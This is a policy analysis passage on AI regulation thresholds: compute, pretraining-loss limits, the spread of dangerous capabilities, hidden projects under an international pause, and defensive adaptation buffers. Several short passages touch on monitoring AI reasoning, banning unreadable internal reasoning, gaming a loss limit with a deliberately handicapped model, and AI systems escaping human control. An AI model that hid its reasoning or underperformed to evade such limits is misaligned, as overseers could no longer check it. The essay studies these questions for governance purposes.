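Even a lower threshold becomes outdated as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Legislators could schedule the threshold to fall at the same rate, but published estimates of that rate range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ and follows a fixed capability would reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years at the lowest rate, and 10²⁴ at a factor of 10 a year. A training run at 10²⁴ might by then cost a million dollars, and a law meant for a handful of companies would cover hundreds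 of organisations. Legislators therefore have to choose between following a fixed capability and covering only the few largest runs, which requires a threshold that rises with budgets.

Capability tests avoid the problem of differing methods. If a model can break into a company's network, it makes no difference whether the ability came from compute, data or long reasoning. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. But a test needs a trained model, and testing with little inference compute can badly understate what that model can do. Someone must also decide which of many thousands of models to test, and training compute is still one of the easiest ways to choose them.

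A rule based on a developer's size would cover an efficient leader, however little compute each of its models took, as well as rich laggards such as SpaceX and Meta. It would miss a small company with excellent methods, a case that California's legislators left for a later law. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that already meet its compute threshold. If meeting either test were enough, every new Claude model would be covered, whatever its training compute.

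California may move in that direction. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are proposals, and covering every company would raise Sacks's worry about start-ups again unless the baseline is light.

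### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests measuring what training has achieved instead of how much compute went into it. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Better data, better methods and more compute all lower the loss, so an efficient leader and a wasteful laggard with equally good pretrained models would get the same score.

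Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example with a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. Crossing Pachocki's window would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the sudden change is an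 artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose OpenAI divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.70 per token, or 700 in total. If Anthropic divides the same passage into 1,300 tokens and predicts it equally well, its loss is 0.54 per token, and it would seem to have passed the limit long ago. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided everyone uses the same test text and no one has trained on it.

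The more serious weakness is that the measure ignores everything after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress over those years.

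Kaplan replied to Pachocki in the article that disclosed Anthropic's compute, where he also published Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but he objects to using loss alone as a limit. He argues that such a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, so the pause might end with a sudden jump. A compute threshold that counts all training, as California's does, at least includes reinforcement learning.

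Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a loss limit. For example, a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They think a loss limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development, and would use it only alongside other measures. Regulators would also need access to a company's models to check their loss, whereas they can estimate training compute from how many chips the company used and for how long.

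## How long a lead lasts and how many actors follow

As methods and chips improve, training a model with a given ability gets cheaper, and more developers can afford it. The effect on the leaders' advantage is less clear. Two groups of researchers have modelled it and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their disagreement affects estimates of how many actors will be able to build a dangerous model, and how soon.

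### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from how much performance a developer gets for its money. The price of hardware determines how many operations a budget i buys, and the quality of the methods determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

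Here f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

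Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a smaller company spends $10 million, and each year a dollar buys four times as much effective compute as the year before. The smaller company matches the leader's first model after about 3.3 years. By then $1 billion buys what $100 billion would have bought at the start, so the leader still has 100 times as much effective compute as the smaller company.

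Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these then spread to smaller companies and eventually to individuals. They assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves.

In an extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) relax these assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending much faster than others, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. They also now publish less about their methods, and both trends lengthen the lead. If a leader releases a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, others get that model's abilities without training anything.

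A lead also shrinks as performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs could already recognise more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a better program is hardly worth paying for. But in trading or a court case, a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot.

### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will eventually produce models nearly as good as the best. They compare a leader whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a follower that always has $1,000 to spend. Both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and methods become 2.8 times more efficient, for both developers. A model trained with effective compute C has a loss of

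L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Ten times more effective compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. As the loss approaches the floor, there is less left to remove, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement. After t years, the follower's loss exceeds the leader's by

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t))

where 3.92 is the yearly growth of the follower's effective compute (1.4 × 2.8) and 14.0 is the leader's (3.92 × 3.57). The gap is largest when

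t = ln(ln 14.0 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

which is about 3.3 years, and then it shrinks. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, the peak comes after about ten years.

The table shows this calculation for several dates. For comparison, the fourth column assumes that capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, as in the Rosetta Stone equation. The best models gained about 0.55 a year on that equation's capability scale. The last column shows how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

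| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Gap in capability, logarithmic scale | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 2.1 | 9.3 years |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 4.3 | 18.6 years |

The leader could not reach the last row in practice, since it would be spending about as much as the world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap in loss changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

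### Whether a small gap in loss matters

The follower's wait keeps getting longer, even while the gap in loss shrinks. Although the two papers' conclusions differ, in both of them the follower eventually reaches any level the leader has reached, and the leader has moved on by then. They disagree about how much the leader's further progress is worth. Gundlach and colleagues measure this progress by a loss that has a floor, so it soon becomes tiny. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to last unless there is a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. If there is a ceiling, they too predict that small developers catch up.

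Small differences in loss can still have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 at the peak, 30 after ten years and roughly 220 after twenty. An ideal observer could therefore detect even the smallest gap in the table within a few paragraphs, though a human reader would need more text.

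They also find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will finish a 500-step task 61% of the time, while one that gets 99% right will finish it less than 1% of the time. Rebuilding a program or breaking into a network is much closer to a 500-step task than to a single exam question.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the convergence to models all approaching the same fixed target, human text. They are unsure whether convergence also occurs with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach things that no human text contains, or in contests where each side looks for situations the other handles badly. Much of what leading developers now do involves these cases. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the later model was far more capable.

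The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better methods also seems to overstate the follower's gains. Gundlach's other 2025 paper, which compares LSTMs and Transformers, found that the largest gains appear only at high compute. As a rough check, the small nanochat project matches GPT-2 seven years later at about a 600th of the original cost, an improvement of 2.5-fold a year from hardware and methods together. At the assumed 3.92-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 14,000-fold.

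The data in *Meek Models* are mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap on a test of general knowledge had narrowed considerably. But price measures the cost of running a model, and a cheap model may have gained much of its ability from an expensive one. When they used the number of parameters as a rough guide to training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing, although they considered the data inconclusive.

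A better test would be to train the best possible model each year for a fixed sum, say $100,000, without using a stronger model's outputs, and compare it with that year's leading model. The comparison should cover loss, ordinary benchmarks, tasks of increasing length, and direct contests between the two models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about capabilities in general, the gap will peak and then shrink on all these measures. If it shrinks only on loss and on benchmarks with a maximum score, developers with large budgets will still have a useful advantage.

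### Counting who could train a dangerous model

The risk from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, depends more on how many other developers have reached it than on how much further the leader advances. Estimating that number requires knowing when a model first had the capability, how much compute it took to train, how fast the compute needed is falling, what the training run costs, and how many organisations have both the money and the skill.

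Suppose the first model to reach a given ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute needed falls to 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months if it falls threefold a year, 12 months if it falls tenfold, and nine months if it falls twentyfold. All three rates are within the range of published estimates. These periods start when a developer first has the model, which can be weeks or months before the public hears of it.

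To turn operations into dollars, assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10¹⁸ operations cost $1.39, and the cost of the run after t years is

cost = $1.39 × (F / 10¹⁸) × m / rᵗ

F is the compute the first developer used, and r is the yearly factor. The multiplier m covers anything that makes the run more expensive for a follower, such as higher rents or less efficient methods. The costs below assume that m is 1.

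| Years after the first model | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $139 million | $139 million |
| 1 | $46 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| 2 | $15 million | $1.4 million | $350,000 |
| 3 | $5 million | $140,000 | $17,000 |

The rent of $2 an hour per chip may be too low for late 2026. The figure of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek's V3 uses the same rate. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google work out to about $5.30 and $11.50 an hour per chip, though some of those chips are newer and do more work per hour. However, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies only $98 million for 10²⁶ FLOP.

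A follower also has to pay for more than the final run. In *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, Allen pointed out that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of hundreds of earlier experiments, later training, and running the model.

These extra costs delay the spread of a capability but don't prevent it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a run that costs m times as much becomes affordable ln m / ln r years later. At tenfold a year, paying rent of $5.30 an hour instead of $2 delays a follower by five months, and a project that costs five times as much as its final run is delayed by about eight months. At threefold a year, the same delays are about 11 and 18 months. An error in the yearly factor therefore matters more in the long run than an error in the hourly rent.

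Lack of skill can also be treated as a delay, at least for developers who can train a large model at all. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th. A developer that far behind would be delayed by 19 months at tenfold a year and by more than three years at threefold. Some organisations have enough money but could not keep a large training run going, so they have to be removed from the list.

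Nobody seems to have measured how many organisations could pay and how many of those have the skill. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the count grows if the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

| Years after the first model | Cost of the run | Organisations able to pay | Share with the skill | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | $14 million | 500 | 10% | 50 |
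| 2 | $1.4 million | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |

If the number of actors tripled each year, it would only be approaching 50 after two years. Actors here include universities and hospitals, and most of the 250 would not want to misuse the model. An estimate of danger therefore has to multiply the total by the small, unknown share that intends harm or might let the model be stolen.

Some dangerous capabilities may require very little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost about $139 at the same rental rate. They worry that similar specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon.

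### Forecasts of how many models cross each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds used in law. It cites estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶.

| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
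|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They first projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute.

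In this forecast, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster every year, which corresponds to Pilz and colleagues' access effect. But the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at about 14 to 16. This suggests that the group near the frontier stays small because the frontier keeps advancing.

No updated count seems to be available for late 2026, but the forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP looks high. Notable models used about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total in 2023. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the total for 2026 would be around 9 × 10²⁷. When Kumar and Manning tested their model on the years 2020 to 2023, they assumed that each year's largest run used 5% to 50% of that year's total. On that assumption, the largest run of 2026 would take between about 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷. Grok 4, the largest known run as of July 2026, is at the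 bottom of that range, though developers may have kept larger runs secret. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less than 10²⁶, even though Anthropic should be one of the companies that cross that line most often if the forecast is right.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not show how many actors there are, because a single company can release several models above the line in a year, and Kumar and Manning's main data source leaves out many less prominent models. More importantly, a company with good methods may build a dangerous model below both lines.

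### Actors who don't need to train

All these counts assume that each actor trains its own model. Once an open-weight model has the dangerous ability, anyone who can run the model has it too. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months on most broad measures. In the invented example, an open-weight model would have the ability before the number of capable developers reached 50.

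Running a large open model takes some money and skill, but far less than training one. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 32 such chips at $2 an hour each costs $64 an hour. Smaller models soon do the same work. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

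Extra inference can bring the date forward again. K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six. If an attempt with either model costs $80, the limit in one of AISI's studies, a success costs an average of $800 with K3 and about $133 with Mythos Preview. Someone who needs to get into one network can easily afford the difference, although a real network would also have defenders.

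The difference matters much more to an actor that needs a steady supply of successes. A government or criminal organisation that wanted 1,000 successes a day would pay $800,000 a day with the weaker model and about $133,000 with the stronger one. The saving would cover a $139 million training run in about seven months, if the organisation knew how to train a model that good. A count of the actors capable of a single attack should therefore include everyone who can download and run a model that occasionally succeeds, while a count for a sustained campaign should include only those with a reliable model or a very large inference budget.

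Access through a company's own service is easier to control than a download. The company can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and update its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues point out that it can do none of this once the model's parameters have been released or stolen.

### Hidden projects during a pause

International agreements to slow AI development face the same problem, because the count of actors must include governments that secretly break the agreement. The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, from a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

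Under the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the forecasters' estimate that inspectors could account for at least 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large, declarable data centres. They report that equipment to monitor activity there would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

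A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a more precise estimate from the plan's supporting documents. A competent Chinese project that started a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a risk of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the deal or forces its members to abandon it. The co-author worries more that the deal will break down or seriously weaken within ten years, which another team member considers about 50% likely.

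Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates of the country's total, 2.7 and 2.8 million, and the smuggled chips would be about a quarter of either. Smuggling chips past export controls is easier than hiding them from inspectors who have the manufacturers' sales records, but these figures show that the plan's estimate of hidden compute is plausible.

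### More compute for safer methods

Plan A deliberately substitutes compute for better methods. Methods are information, which a hidden project can copy, while inspectors can count and guard chips. The plan therefore slows the improvement of methods and gets most of its progress from larger training runs. Developers would also give up efficient but unsafe techniques and use more compute to reach the same capability. For example, they could ban models that reason in internal signals nobody can read, and use less efficient models that reason in ordinary text.

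The plan would also make methods public so that outsiders can check them. The co-author estimates that hidden projects could then use about 38% of the progress made under the deal. That figure would fall to 24% if only selected auditors saw the methods, and to 7% under the strictest secrecy, but then the public could no longer judge whether the research was safe.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* mainly warns that, during the slowdown, developers would publish dangerous methods that the deal then forbids anyone to use, while companies and countries keep accumulating chips. If the deal collapsed, or one member secretly broke it, a developer could run those methods on those chips almost immediately. The number of projects able to do this would also grow throughout the 2030s. The co-author accepts that idle chips are dangerous in a breakdown. Under the plan, American data centres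 would be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

A reader of *AI 2040* objected that if researchers keep publishing, one of them may find a method so efficient that it needs only modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would then achieve little. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication. One person pointed out in reply that most progress in methods depends on scale, which makes a small laboratory less likely to find such a method. Another asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using the method themselves. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, but expects that point to be decades away if the deal slows progress.

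### Did Anthropic's figures shorten the safe pause?

When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN, a LessWrong user, saw it as very bad news for agreements like Plan A. Plan A can make methods public only if inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

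If a dangerous model takes a tenth of the compute that planners expected, hidden projects reach it earlier by the time it takes methods to improve tenfold. That is 25 months if methods improve threefold a year, but more than five and a half years if an agreement slows the improvement to 1.5-fold a year. The more an agreement slows this improvement, the more years of safety its members lose by overestimating the required compute at the start.

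Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The reply is much more reassuring about small clusters than about a secret government project. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and almost 24 years for one of 1.5 × 10²⁷. A project with 1.5 million chips would need two days for the smaller run and a month for the larger one.

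The plan's estimate of more than a decade must therefore be based on something other than a single training run of either size. It covers the time a hidden project would need to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating pace. Besides training, that would take compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Anthropic's figures shorten the estimate if they mean that this whole process needs less compute, but we cannot tell that from the size of its training runs alone.

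A stricter agreement would leave less room for such errors at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out MIRI's proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and postpone superintelligence for decades if necessary. But a cluster of 5,000 chips can do 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, so inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Even if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 58-fold in ten years.

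### Building defences before a capability spreads

Toner, a policy researcher, separates two aims that people often confuse. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever models are the most advanced, so it can focus on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from terrorists. As that ability gets cheaper, authorities have to watch more people, and the controls become more intrusive and less effective.

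She compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

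Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when the first models gain a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. Pilz and colleagues call this time a critical period and want leading developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and tell governments what they find. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want society to reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

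Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gives defenders a buffer until other developers match it. If the forecasts for Chinese models are right, a Chinese model will match its general capability about eight to 11 months after its announcement. The buffer will be somewhat longer if Chinese models remain further behind in hacking than they are overall.

That time is long enough for some defences. A software company can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. Toner also suggests helping the operators of power and water systems to change their security practices, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an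 expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

Many of these measures take years. If replacing the vulnerable equipment in a power grid takes three years and the buffer lasts eight months, the work has to begin more than two years before any model can attack the grid. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, so that preparation can start before a model has them. She also supports modest delays in the spread of these abilities, such as keeping the strongest models private for months or years. She thought that by early 2025 developers could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that ability had begun.

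Leading developers can use their better models and larger supply of chips to defend others, for example by running many copies of a model that looks for intrusions. This works less well if the gap in capability is small, or if attacking is much easier than defending. A slightly weaker model might help someone design a toxin that even the best model cannot find a cure for. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the development of such capabilities in advance, and should prepare early to do so.

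Gundlach and colleagues see a similar "governance window" while the best models are far ahead of cheap ones. They suggest a responsible developer could lengthen this window by investing heavily, which would give it more time to study dangerous abilities before others have them. But that would also concentrate power in the developer, and the extra investment could speed up its rivals.

Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly and several new dangers arrive at once. Her proposal also applies only to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.
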